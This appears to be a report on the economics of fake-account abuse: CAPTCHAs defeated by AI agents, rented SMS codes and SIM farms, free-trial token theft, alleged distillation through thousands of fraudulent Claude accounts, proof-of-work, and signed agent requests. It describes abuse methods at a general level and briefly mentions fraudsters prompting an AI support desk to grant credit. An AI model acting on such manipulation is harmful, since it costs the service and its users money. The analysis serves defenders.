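Privacy has affected companies' choice of CAPTCHA. Cloudflare stopped using reCAPTCHA in 2020, partly because of concerns about sharing data with Google and partly because Google had decided to charge for it. Two years later it released Turnstile, which it presents as the more private option. In the October benchmark, though, Turnstile, which collects less data, also detected fewer agents. The benchmark compared only three systems, so this may be a coincidence, but a link is plausible because an agent in a normal browser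 differs from a person mainly in its behavior and history, and a service can't use either without recording it.

### Are CAPTCHAs obsolete?

Liu and colleagues say that agents have made traditional CAPTCHAs obsolete. They argue that even a 50% machine success rate is a critical failure. A sound defence, in their view, has to push that rate close to zero, because one successful attempt may give access to sensitive data.

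The time users spend on CAPTCHAs strengthens this case. Take the earlier example of 10,000 sign-ups a day, 500 of them abusive. If a puzzle takes 32 seconds, Cloudflare's average before Turnstile, the 9,500 real people spend a total of 84 hours on puzzles every day, or about two working weeks. It is hard to defend taking that much of their time when the attacker can buy 500 solutions for $2.50 or less.

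hCaptcha (2026) replies that CAPTCHAs raise attackers' costs and slow them down, which reduces the total number of attacks. It also says that most users of its paid versions never see a puzzle. The company sells CAPTCHAs, so it would say this, but the argument is sound as far as it goes. The calculation above counts only the 500 abusive sign-ups that still arrive. It leaves out those that would have come if the page had been open to any script.

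Spammers may open many accounts, as they did on mastodon.social in May 2023, where the spam died down after Mastodon added a CAPTCHA. At $1 to $3 per thousand solutions, keeping up the peak of 900 sign-ups a minute would have cost $54 to $162 an hour. The higher price would have used up the spammers' total takings of about $2,000 in about 12 hours. Even a fraction of a cent per account matters to a business that opens 54,000 accounts an hour and makes almost nothing from each.

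The same calculation gives a very different result for the Boom Protocol wave of 2026, in which one server blocked seven attempts an hour. Solving a CAPTCHA for each of those attempts would have cost around 50 cents a day. If the attacker used the API, a CAPTCHA on the web form might never have appeared.

So the near-zero standard is right for some services and far too strict for others. PyPI has good reason to worry about a single malicious account, so it can treat its CAPTCHA only as a filter for careless scripts and has to rely on other measures for everything else. A forum that mostly gets bulk advertising can do well with a puzzle that half of all agents solve, as long as an account there isn't worth much.

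Services can also use a hidden score to decide who gets a puzzle, so that most people don't see one and a person with a low score still has a chance to get in. This works less well if the score misses the bots, as reCAPTCHA v3 missed the disguised script. A small forum is probably better off using puzzles, like other strict checks, only during an attack, since it then doesn't have to collect data on every visitor the rest of the time.

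## Phone verification and the market in rented numbers

Solving a CAPTCHA costs an attacker half a cent or less, so services that want a check that costs attackers more often ask for a phone number and text a code to it. They rely on phone companies to make extra numbers harder to get, since the companies charge for numbers and in some countries ask for identification before issuing them. Anyone can open several free email addresses in an afternoon, but few people would pay for several phone contracts just to repeat a free trial.

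Phone verification also needs a limit on how many accounts can share a number. In 2023, Google allowed two accounts per number and Amazon one, according to *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* (2023).

### Numbers rented for one message

A correct code shows only that the applicant could read one text message sent to the number they gave, and an attacker can buy that access without owning a phone. A rental service's customer picks a platform and a country, and the seller passes on the code when it arrives. The seller can then rent out the same number for another platform. Anton Dek, a researcher quoted in the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, says one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Sellers recover the cost of the card on popular apps and make their profit on the rest.

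Large sellers run SIM farms, which are racks of devices that hold many SIM cards and let a computer read their messages. They also use virtual numbers from companies that sell messaging to businesses. Virtual numbers are cheap, but their records often identify them as virtual, and many platforms refuse them. A number on a physical SIM card looks much like any other customer's.

Some websites publish incoming texts for anyone to read. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) found that nearly 80% of the messages on such sites contained a one-time code. Messages linked to fake accounts had risen from thousands a year in 2018 to millions.

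### What Google learned a decade ago

Merchants were already selling phone-verified accounts by 2014. That year, in *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues reported buying 2,217 phone-verified Google accounts from seven merchants. The accounts cost 8.5 to 50 cents each, while Yahoo accounts cost less than a cent. All the Google accounts worked on delivery, but Google disabled 68% of them within a month.

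Then the price of verified accounts fell by 30–40%, apparently because merchants had discovered free internet phone numbers. By combining several free services, they could get 25 Google accounts from one solved CAPTCHA, so the phone check added little cost. Google blocked the numbers from this source and limited other internet numbers, and those of some Indian and Indonesian phone companies, to one account each, and prices went back up. The researchers suggest that services watch these prices, because a sudden drop is an early sign that a defence is failing.

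They also found that merchants typically had access to a number for less than an hour, compared with about a month for honest users. A service could exploit this by asking for a second code a few weeks later, before allowing the account to be used for anything sensitive. The seller would then have to keep the number available, which ties up a SIM card. However, some honest users will have changed their number by then.

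### The Cambridge price index

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) has tracked the price of rented codes daily since July 2024. It covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), which its creators published in *Science*. They identified seventeen sellers, ranked them by web traffic and focused on the top ten. A program collects prices and stock from four of these at a time. COTSI's *Methodology* says that the averages give more weight to offers with more codes available, and that some sellers probably resell others' numbers, so the listed stock may count some numbers twice.

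These are the average prices in five countries for the year to July 2025, and what 10,000 codes would cost:

| Country | One code | 10,000 codes |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $800 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| United States | $0.26 | $2,600 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $32,400 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID.

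Even at the British price, phone verification codes would have made the 2023 spam attack on mastodon.social unprofitable. At the attack's peak, they would have cost the spammers $5,400 an hour, more than twice what the whole campaign earned.

When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts with rented numbers, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big seller's numbers and more than 90% of the time with another's. They attributed much of the difference to whether the numbers came from virtual or physical SIM cards. If a seller charges for failed attempts, 10,000 US accounts at the average price would cost about $12,400 at the lower success rate and at most $2,900 at the higher one. Platforms can therefore raise attackers' costs considerably by recognizing virtual numbers.

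Prices also depend on the platform. Codes for Grindr and Shopify averaged 8 cents worldwide, compared with 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. The Jerusalem Post reported that a US number cost about $3 for WhatsApp but 8 cents for X. Jon Roozenbeek, a co-author of the study, thought stricter vetting might explain the higher prices for messaging apps. WhatsApp says it also uses technical and behavioural signals to screen users.

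High prices for numbers in one country do little to protect a platform that accepts numbers from everywhere. Facebook users can't easily see where an account was registered, so someone targeting Japanese users can buy British verification codes. WhatsApp and Telegram make the number visible, so a convincing local account needs a local number. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, but the researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. They suspect that influence campaigns caused the rises, though the price data don't identify the buyers.

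If a platform distrusted phone numbers from countries where they are cheap, it would mostly hurt honest people. In the 2014 study, over 90% of registrations were legitimate even at the mobile carriers that abusers used most. Only internet phone providers had mostly abusive registrations.

### Several accounts on one number

The price of a number isn't necessarily the price of an account. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, work out the difference. Suppose that a number costs K and supports m accounts, and that each account also needs c for things it can't share, such as a CAPTCHA solution. An attacker who uses every number to its limit pays, per account,

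K/m + c

If each account needed its own number, it would cost K + c.

The paper applies this to 2014 prices, when a code for a single account cost 14 cents and a SIM card cost 14 to 42 cents. With five accounts per card, each account cost between 3.4 and 9 cents, including about half a cent for the CAPTCHA and email address, compared with 14.6 cents for an account with its own code. A service that assumed one number per account would therefore overestimate the attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. With recent Cambridge code prices for the US and UK, the factor is 1.2 to 4.3.

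A strict limit on accounts per number closes this gap without affecting people who want only one account. At the higher SIM price in 2014, a limit of three would have been enough. Making SIM cards more expensive works less well, because attackers can spread the increase over several accounts. But a limit at one service doesn't stop a seller from using the same card on many others.

### The SIMCARTEL raids

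In October 2025, police in Latvia shut down a service that rented out phone numbers from more than 80 countries. Europol and Eurojust, the EU agencies for police and judicial cooperation, supported the operation, named SIMCARTEL. Officers seized 1,200 SIM devices, 40,000 SIM cards and five servers. The State Police of Latvia's *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel” Valsts policija likvidē IT infrastruktūru, kas izmantota tiešsaistes krāpšanās* estimates that customers had opened about 50 million accounts and that the numbers worked on more than 160 online services.

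That is about 1,250 accounts for each seized card, or roughly eight per card on each service. The real figures are probably lower, because the operators must have replaced cards over time, but a farm can apparently still supply a number cheaply.

Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) reports seven arrests and lists the frauds linked to the service. Some criminals posed on WhatsApp as a son or daughter who had a new number and urgently needed money. Others pretended to buy second-hand goods, ran fake shops and investment sites, or phoned people claiming to be police officers.

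Investigators had found about 3,200 victims in Austria and Latvia, with losses of nearly €5 million. That is about 10 euro cents for each of the 50 million accounts, hardly more than a cheap verification code costs. Customers would have had little reason to keep buying codes for that return, so either most of the losses remain undiscovered or most accounts served other purposes, such as spam or fake followers.

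No one seems to have published an estimate of how the raids affected code prices. Cambridge reported in December 2025, two months after the raids, that sellers kept millions of codes available for Britain and the US, so buyers probably had little trouble finding another supplier.

### Laws against SIM farms

The UK has since become the first country in Europe to ban SIM farms. The law received royal assent in April 2026, and the ban was in force by early November. Jackson (2026), in *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks*, describes a SIM farm as a device that can use five or more SIM cards, together or in turn. The penalty is an unlimited fine in England and Wales and a £5,000 fine in Scotland and Northern Ireland, according to The Independent's *UK wages war on ‘sim farms’ in scam crackdown*. The Home Office has issued guidance on the lawful uses of these devices.

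As the ban took effect, the mobile operator VodafoneThree announced that its intelligence had led to eight arrests and the recovery of more than a million stolen card details. That case concerned fraudulent text messages, but a National Crime Agency official quoted in *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026) said that SIM farms also let criminals create "huge numbers of fake online accounts". Phone companies can help because a farm's SIM cards connect through their networks, whereas a website receives only one number at a time.

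The ban may not make British codes much more expensive, because a farm outside the UK could hold British cards, just as the farm in Latvia held cards from many countries. Russia has had a similar problem since it banned people from registering accounts for others. Sellers had suspended Russian numbers by September 2025, but sellers based in Russia went on offering foreign ones.

India instead limits how many numbers each person can have. Free Press Journal's *New SIM Rules Take Effect Across India* (2026) explains that phone companies must refuse new connections to anyone who already has nine, or six in some regions, and must start checking this in real time by the end of November 2026. Few honest people need more than nine numbers, but a farm with 40,000 Indian cards would need at least 4,445 people's identities. Criminals can borrow or steal identities, but this is harder than buying cards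 in bulk.

### What agents change

Agents help fake account suppliers with sign-up steps other than entering the verification code, such as filling in an unfamiliar form or working out why a number failed. They make little difference to entering the code, because a script can copy six digits into a box just as well. Suppliers were already registering accounts automatically and in bulk before they had agents.

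How much an agent saves over a paid worker depends on the price of the phone number. Suppose a worker completes a sign-up for 10 cents and an agent does it for 2 cents. With a British code at 10 cents, the total falls from 20 cents to 12, a saving of 40%. With a Japanese code at $4.93, it falls from $5.03 to $4.95, a saving of less than 2%.

Agents may have a bigger effect on demand, because they make each account more useful. Cambridge mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used AI to hold automated conversations. At the average price of 10 cents per code for X, verifying all of them would cost $114, probably far less than paying people to write the posts. If more buyers want such networks, the price of codes may rise, as it seems to have done before elections.

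### People without a suitable number

Filters that block virtual numbers also block people who have no other kind. In an online discussion of the Cambridge study *Price of a bot army revealed across online platforms*, one commenter said they had no smartphone or mobile contract, only an internet number that most sites treated as fake, and often had to rent codes to open legitimate accounts. This is only one anecdote, but it shows how strict checks can push honest applicants to buy from the sellers those checks are meant to defeat.

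Limits per number can also exclude people who share a phone. Google's *Verify your account* suggests that people use a relative's or friend's number if Google rejects their own. That helps only if the other number hasn't reached its limit, and later security codes may then go to someone else's phone. Texts can also arrive late where networks are crowded or poorly maintained.

When a phone company reassigns a number that someone has given up, the new holder may find that the previous one, or a SIM farm, has already used up the limit. The new holder may also receive codes for the previous holder's accounts, as happens with lapsed email domains. Public numbers are worse because anyone can read their messages, and *Your Code is 0000* found that even banks and governments sent codes to them.

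Some services send each number to an outside company for a risk score. DMA's *Mobile phone Verification* (2014) raised early on the possibility that this was discriminatory. An applicant refused for a low score may never learn the reason, or even that the score exists.

Handing over a phone number also puts privacy at risk. Most people give the same number everywhere, so a leak can connect accounts they meant to keep apart, and a number is harder to replace than an email alias. One seller of rented codes told The Jerusalem Post that its customers included "ordinary individuals concerned about protecting their personal data". Sellers have an interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable. On a forum like Kyle Kingsbury's, where some members are closeted, a phone requirement could keep out people who would be willing to write an application.

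Services also sometimes use phone numbers for purposes other than the one they were collected for. *How to protect your phone number on Twitter* explains that Twitter sometimes locked accounts it took for bots until the owner supplied a number, which could then stay on the account. In 2022, Twitter agreed to pay $150 million to settle US government charges that it had used phone numbers and email addresses collected for security to target advertising. A service that needs numbers only to limit accounts per number could keep a scrambled version of each one, made with a secret key, and delete the original. It would still recognize a repeated number but couldn't use it for advertising, and a thief without the key would get nothing useful.

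## Free trials, payment cards and proof of work

A phone verification code for a US number costs an attacker about 26 cents. That is enough to make spam unprofitable for many spammers, but it does much less to protect a free trial of an AI service, because the trial includes computing that costs the company money and that an abuser can use or sell. AI companies usually measure this computing in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes (not the iLands currency of the same name). The more tokens a new account may use, the more it is worth to someone who opens accounts in bulk.

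### Computing that can be resold

AI companies pay for every answer they give a trial user, while an ordinary software company spends almost nothing on one more trial. *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft is wreaking havoc* (Roberts, 2026) reports Collison's estimate that token thieves make up one in six new customer sign-ups. Emily Sands, head of data and AI at Stripe, which processes payments for many AI companies, said that abusers open several accounts at each of several companies and have agents use up the tokens in minutes. The tokens are gone by the time anyone looks into a suspicious account.

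Stripe's figures also give a rough idea of what a trial is worth. Lin and Wang, in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse*, report that the company's fraud tool, Radar, blocked more than 550,000 risky trials at four AI companies in two months. They estimate that this saved $4.4 million in computing, or $8 a trial. An abuser who resells the computing will get less, but even at a quarter of the price, the account brings in $2, 20 times as much as the spammer's account in the first section. The phone code, CAPTCHA solution and email address needed to open it together cost about 30 cents.

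*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes middlemen who resell access to AI models, but warns that the underlying report relies largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence.

The growth rate of the abuse is less clear. Lin and Wang say that Stripe's models detected 6.2 times as many abusive trials in February 2026 as in November 2025. In May, Sands said only that such abuse had "more than doubled" in six months. The first figure counts detections, so it may partly reflect a better detector. Stripe also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a remedy.

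### Why ChatPRD ended its free trials

ChatPRD is an AI service that helps product managers plan software. In *How I fight token fraud as a solo founder*, its founder, Vo (2026), reports losing tens of thousands of dollars to token fraud in a year and spending almost all available engineering energy on fighting it.

Some people farmed ChatPRD's free trials, and others resold its promotional codes. Some built relays around the product, which apparently let outsiders send their own requests through it at ChatPRD's expense. Somebody connected a custom tool that kept an account working around the clock. Vo also found that ChatPRD, a product management tool, had paid for maps for the video games Roblox and Fortnite. Many specialized AI products run on a general-purpose model, which will often do whatever a user asks.

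Vo responded with business rules and technical defences. The tools Vo lists include Radar, a bot detector, a firewall and a login service, as well as an AI tool that classified suspected fraud in real time. Vo also warns that fraudsters can exploit an AI support desk, presumably by prompting it to grant credit or restore an account. Vo eventually ended free trials permanently.

That deals with trial farming, but relays and round-the-clock workers can also run on paid accounts. If a subscription costs $15 a month and a program running nonstop uses 50 cents of computing an hour, it will use up the fee in 30 hours and consume $360 of computing over a 30-day month. A company that charges a flat fee therefore still needs to limit use.

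Runbear, another small AI company, came to a different conclusion. Somebody had posted a link to its trial in an online community, more or less inviting people to farm AI credits. People invented businesses to qualify, and the traffic came in waves. Runbear had a bot that detected the odd sign-ups but didn't stop them. The company still decided not to make trials difficult for everyone, and instead tried to make coordinated farming hard to scale. That may be the better policy for a company with engineers to spare, but for a founder working alone, the time spent on fraud may be worth more than the customers a trial brings in.

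### Borrowing a platform's good name

A trial can be valuable even if it includes very little computing. LearnWorlds hosts online courses and lets its customers send email through it. Touil (2026), in *Phisher Abuses LearnWorlds Trials to Send 13,000 Fake Notices*, reports that a phisher used 570 free trials to send fake YouTube copyright notices from the platform's mail servers. Spam filters judge a message partly by the sender's record, so the notices probably benefited from the good record of LearnWorlds's real customers. The email bomber who opened trial organizations at Microsoft gained the same advantage.

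The phisher sent about 23 notices per trial. If each sign-up cost 30 cents, the campaign cost $171, or 1.3 cents a notice. With a limit of three emails per trial, each notice would have cost 10 cents and the phisher would have needed more than 4,300 accounts. LearnWorlds could also let trial customers email only people who have confirmed they want the messages. A teacher could still test the system on a few colleagues, and nobody would need to enter a card number.

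### The fraudulent accounts at Anthropic

The largest published cases of bulk accounts at an AI company were instead for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another model's answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges.

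Much of this traffic came through proxy services, which resell access to accounts they control. One of them ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

These numbers soon looked small. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns:

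| Company accused | Exchanges in the February statement | Exchanges in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| Zhipu | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days |

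According to Anthropic, Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts, which relied on residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual cards (card numbers that exist only online). When Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to the second pool. In an earlier letter to US lawmakers, summarized by Lawfare, Anthropic had counted more than 25,000 accounts in about six weeks.

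At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each. A daily limit per account would have caught this, but not another scheme in the September report, in which Moonshot allegedly passed its own customers' questions to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. That scheme sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts over ten days. If the accounts made no other requests, each averaged fewer than six a day, which is fewer than many ordinary users make.

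Most of the accused companies have said little. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported on the February statement. Chen and Zhang (2026) note in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that in June, Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times. 林 (2026) writes in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that after the September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek didn't reply to questions sent outside office hours.

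In July, US officials made a related accusation, that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee's sarcastic reply that the company must then have trained a leading model in the 15 days between the two releases. This is a fair objection to the claim about Fable, but it doesn't address the accounts that Anthropic says were using older Claude models.

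China's commerce ministry rejected the US accusations as groundless and called distillation a normal technical and commercial matter, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Critics elsewhere find Anthropic's complaint hypocritical because AI companies train their own models on other people's work. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. Several experts quoted by Shen point out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

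These arguments concern whether distillation is wrong, and have little bearing on whether somebody opened thousands of accounts under false names. The main evidence for that is Anthropic's own logs, which outsiders can't inspect, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic says it matched network addresses and request details to particular companies, in some cases with help from other firms. Three US agencies also named six Chinese companies in a joint warning on 8 September, according to MeriTalk, though the agencies may have relied partly on the AI companies' data. Anthropic can probably count suspicious accounts quite well, but it is harder to establish who was behind them and what they did with the answers.

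After the February case, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it called the routes that fraudsters exploited most. By September, it could also require people to prove their identity if their accounts showed signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. The US agencies recommend that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. Altered answers could be worse for an innocent customer than a ban, because a banned customer knows about the ban and can appeal.

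The distillers may also have offered free trials themselves to collect users' data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered, and then extended, a free trial of one of its models partly to collect developers' sessions and replay them through Claude.

### Cards, deposits and smaller allowances

A service that asks for a payment card before a trial relies on banks to limit how many cards each person has, much as a phone check relies on phone companies. Virtual cards weaken that limit, because some issuers let a customer create many numbers for one account. A company that sees each number only once can't tell that they belong to the same account.

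Stripe handles many more payments than any one of its customers. Lin and Wang explain that Stripe's Radar checks whether a card has been used for other trials, whether those trials led to a paid subscription, and whether the charge went through. The first digits of a card number can also show that the card is virtual. Radar combines this with information about the device, network address and email domain to give each applicant a risk score.

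Stripe says that the tool predicts abuse with 90% accuracy, but that figure is less informative than it seems. If one sign-up in six is abusive, a tool that let everybody in would be right 83% of the time. With 90% accuracy, there would be 600 mistakes in 6,000 sign-ups. If half of those mistakes were honest applicants turned away, the tool would reject 300 of the 5,000 honest applicants, or 6%.

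Sands gives a more impressive result from one customer. After the customer blocked fraudulent accounts, the share of its trials that led to a subscription rose from 1 in 25 to 1 in 3. If none of the blocked applicants would have paid, the customer had refused about 88% of its trials. But the subscription rate also rises when a filter refuses honest people who only want to look around, so it is a poor measure of the filter's mistakes.

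A service can require a refundable deposit, which abusers lose if they are caught. Honest users get it back, but they need to have the money to spare. A deposit doesn't deter abusers who pay with stolen cards, because the money belongs to someone else and the service may have to return it.

Giving away less is usually the cheapest change a company can make. Stripe's *Free trial abuse* recommends restricting valuable features and capping what each trial account can use. In the following example, a trial includes $8 of computing, which an abuser can resell for $2. Each sign-up costs the abuser 30 cents, and a virtual card costs another 50 cents. The service takes a $5 deposit and catches half of all abusers before returning it.

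| Measure | Abuser's average result per account | Cost to an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.70 profit | none |
| Card on file | $1.20 profit | card details, and perhaps a forgotten charge |
| $5 deposit | 80 cents loss | $5 until the trial ends |
| Allowance cut to $1 | 5 cents loss | most of the trial |

The prices are invented, but the order is probably right for many services. Requiring a card helps only if new cards are expensive for the abuser or if the service can recognize that several cards belong to one person. The smaller allowance works even if the service doesn't detect any abusers.

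A company can reduce the effect of the cut by releasing the allowance slowly. If it gives out the same $8 at 50 cents a day, a real customer has 16 days to try the product, and an abuser can't spend it all before anyone has checked the account. The daily limit would inconvenience someone who wants to test a big project in one afternoon, so the company could offer to lift it for anyone who leaves a deposit.

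Roberts describes another possibility, in which customers pay in digital currency, continuously, as they use AI services. Stripe and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase are both working on this. Service would stop when an account ran out of money, so nobody could leave a large unpaid bill. But there would also be no free trial, except for whatever the company chose to give away.

### Proof of work

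Proof of work charges the visitor's device instead of the visitor. The server sends a random string of characters, and the device has to find a number that, when a standard formula scrambles it together with the string, gives a result beginning with a set number of zero bits. It can only guess. Each extra bit doubles the average number of guesses, so a puzzle of d bits takes

2^d tries on average

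The server can check the answer with a single calculation.

A 20-bit puzzle takes about a million tries, or about one second on a processor core that makes a million tries a second. Solving one puzzle for each of 500,000 accounts would take that core about six days, or a machine with 64 such cores under two and a half hours. At 5 cents an hour for each core, the total cost would be about $7. Renting a single US phone number costs about 18,000 times as much as one solution.

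An old phone might manage 50,000 tries a second. Its owner would wait 21 seconds on average, and because solving the puzzle is a matter of luck, about one person in twenty would wait more than a minute. Raising the difficulty doesn't help, because a puzzle that cost the attacker just 1 cent per account would take 12 minutes on the rented core and about four hours on the phone. Douceur's argument about unequal resources applies here, and the gap is wider still if the attacker uses a graphics card, which can make billions of tries a second.

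The best-known current use of proof of work is Anubis, a free tool that the programmer Xe Iaso released in January 2025. It protects websites from crawlers that collect text for AI companies by making each visitor's browser solve a puzzle before it shows the page. In March 2025, an administrator at the GNOME software project reported that the project had received about 81,000 requests in two and a half hours, and that only 3% had passed Anubis. Most of the others probably came from bots, though some may have come from people who had turned off JavaScript, which the puzzle needs.

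That August, the security researcher Tavis Ormandy argued that the puzzle itself achieves almost nothing. At Anubis's usual difficulty, finding a solution took about 65,000 tries, and the solution remained valid for a week. Ormandy calculated that a crawler could solve the puzzle for all of the roughly 11,500 sites then using Anubis in about six minutes. The same month, the code-hosting nonprofit Codeberg said that AI crawlers had learned to solve the puzzles. The Free Software Foundation refused to use Anubis and compared it to malware, because it makes visitors' computers do useless calculations. Iaso had presented the puzzle as a stopgap to allow time to develop better ways of recognizing automated browsers.

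GNOME's experience is consistent with Ormandy's calculation because many crawlers in 2025 fetched pages without running the code in them, so they failed however easy the puzzle was. In effect, Anubis tested whether a visitor had a working browser. An agent that drives an ordinary browser passes this test because the browser solves the puzzle automatically. Proof of work therefore protects sign-up pages from simple scripts but hardly affects agents.

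Proof of work does suit a service that welcomes agents. In *Bulletin*, Harper describes a message board where any program or person can register by solving a 20-bit puzzle, and new accounts start on probation. Harper says the puzzle "does not resist a funded adversary", but it discourages careless mass registration. It also intrudes on users' privacy less than most sign-up checks, because it collects no phone number, card or typing record.

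### Who loses the free trial

Castle points out that companies that suffer from abuse tend to make their free plans more restrictive. Some of the startups that Sands described have ended trials altogether. People with a company card can usually pay for a month to try a service. Paying is harder for a student, or for a volunteer who wants to find out whether a small free project could use an AI service.

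A card requirement also shuts out people who don't have a card, including many teenagers. Some adults use prepaid or virtual cards because they worry about fraud or have forgotten to cancel a trial before. A filter that flags such cards as suspicious may block these adults too. The tighter checks on educational accounts at Anthropic could also delay honest students, especially at schools the company doesn't recognize.

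Card and phone requirements don't seem to be very common in business software so far. AIBuilder Marketplace's *SaaS Signup & Checkout Friction Report 2026* covers hands-on tests of 309 tools in October and November 2026. Of the 206 tools for which the testers could check this, 14 (7%) required a card to start a free plan or trial. Three of 73 (4%) required a phone number. The tools were mostly for small and medium-sized companies, and AIBuilder Marketplace chose them because it could test them, so the figures are weak evidence about AI services in particular. They also leave out most of the tools that refused the testers an account.

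The same tests show why people hesitate to leave a card. When the testers cancelled, they typically had to click through four screens and two offers to stay. In 4 of 22 tools, they couldn't find a cancel button. They usually got a first useful result within two minutes, which suggests that a fairly small allowance is enough for a first impression.

The testers opened accounts at hundreds of companies within a month and had an AI assistant run the tests. When a trial required a card, they cancelled the trial before the first charge. To a fraud detector that checks a card's history across many companies, they may have looked a lot like token thieves.

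Companies could keep offering some free access by giving it to groups. For example, a school could get one shared allowance for a class of thirty, with a daily limit for each student. The company would then check one school instead of thirty cards, and a fraudster who invented a school would get only one allowance.

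## Signed agents: telling permitted automation from abuse

People now use AI agents to compare prices, book flights and cancel subscriptions, so a service that blocks all automated visitors also blocks some of its own customers. One person asked ChatGPT's browser mode to cancel a phone subscription, "but Cloudflare stopped it", according to a Hacker News comment in The AI Downside's *‘Cloudflare Stopped It’* (2026). This is a single complaint, on a site that collects complaints about AI.

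*AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarizes larger-scale data for July to September 2026 from Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud. Arkose linked none of the sessions of an agent called Instinct to an attack, but 96.8% of them looked medium or high risk because Instinct used techniques common among attackers. A site that admitted only low-risk visitors would have turned away nearly everyone who used Instinct.

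Overall, Arkose classified 77.4% of agent sessions as legitimate, compared with 7.9% of sessions by known bots. Blocking every agent would stop more than three legitimate sessions for every one that wasn't. Abuse is far more common on sign-up pages, where Arkose classified 70.5% of registration sessions as attempts to open fake accounts, though Lagonsin doesn't specify whether that figure includes registrations by people.

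A site may not be able to tell permitted automation from abuse by watching what a visitor does. HUMAN Security's *2026 State of AI Traffic and Cyberthreat Benchmark* (2026) points out that a shopping assistant and a fraud operation can both browse quickly and check out, and differ only in intent. Knowing whose agent it is would help, but many visitors give a false name or none.

### Bots posing as agents, and agents posing as browsers

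In November 2025, the security company Radware warned in *The AI Identity Dilemma* that attackers were building bots to impersonate agents from OpenAI, Google and others. A site can let a search engine's crawler read its pages and refuse anything the crawler tries to submit. But agents have to submit forms to be useful, so a site that allows them by name also lets any bot using that name submit forms.

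Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* that one online marketplace received 414,210 visits from bots posing as a popular consumer agent during a week in October 2026, or about 41 a minute. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned errors. The bots were credential stuffing, or trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. They made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents counted across five industries that week.

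The figures come from Cequence, which sells bot management and so has a commercial interest in the problem. Pogorelec doesn't name the marketplace or the agent, so the case is hard to check. The diagnosis is still convincing, because a real assistant would sometimes log in successfully or look at a product. The comparison with genuine agents is weaker, since Cequence's customers may not be typical and one big attack can make up most of a week's count.

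Cequence also tracked an attacker who used the names of 32 AI bots, including OpenAI and Claude crawlers, while searching websites for passwords, private keys and cloud settings left in public view (Ahmed, 2026, *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials*). A site that trusted the names in its log would have mistaken the attacker for 32 different visitors.

Genuine agents can be just as hard to recognize. The day after a big consumer platform launched a personal agent in September, a telephone company noticed a new stream of automated traffic, which grew within three weeks from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, completed the extra login step, read bills and put phones in shopping carts while appearing to be ordinary desktop browsers. Pogorelec doesn't name the platform, but the description fits Meta's Muse, which Lagonsin says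 appears as Chrome.

A browser update exposed this traffic. The telephone company's customers took about two weeks to install the new version, but the share of agent traffic using it rose from almost none to 98% in 48 hours, which suggests that one operator updated all the browsers together. This method wouldn't detect an agent that runs in each customer's own browser. The company judged more than 270,000 of the transactions in the agent traffic to be automated but harmless, and let them continue under observation.

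Cequence advises sites to ignore an agent's name, monitor its behaviour during the session, and reserve extra checks for payments and account changes. At one consumer brand, it used behaviour to block 3.51 million unauthorized login attempts in a month, although about 82% of that traffic had scored too low for ordinary bot detection to flag. This works less well for new accounts because a sign-up is short and the applicant has no earlier sessions for comparison.

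### How a signed request works

Web Bot Auth is a set of proposed standards that would let an agent prove which operator it belongs to. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the main one, in which the operator signs with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key but can't use that key to make a new signature.

1. The operator publishes its public key at a fixed web address on its own site, such as agent.example.
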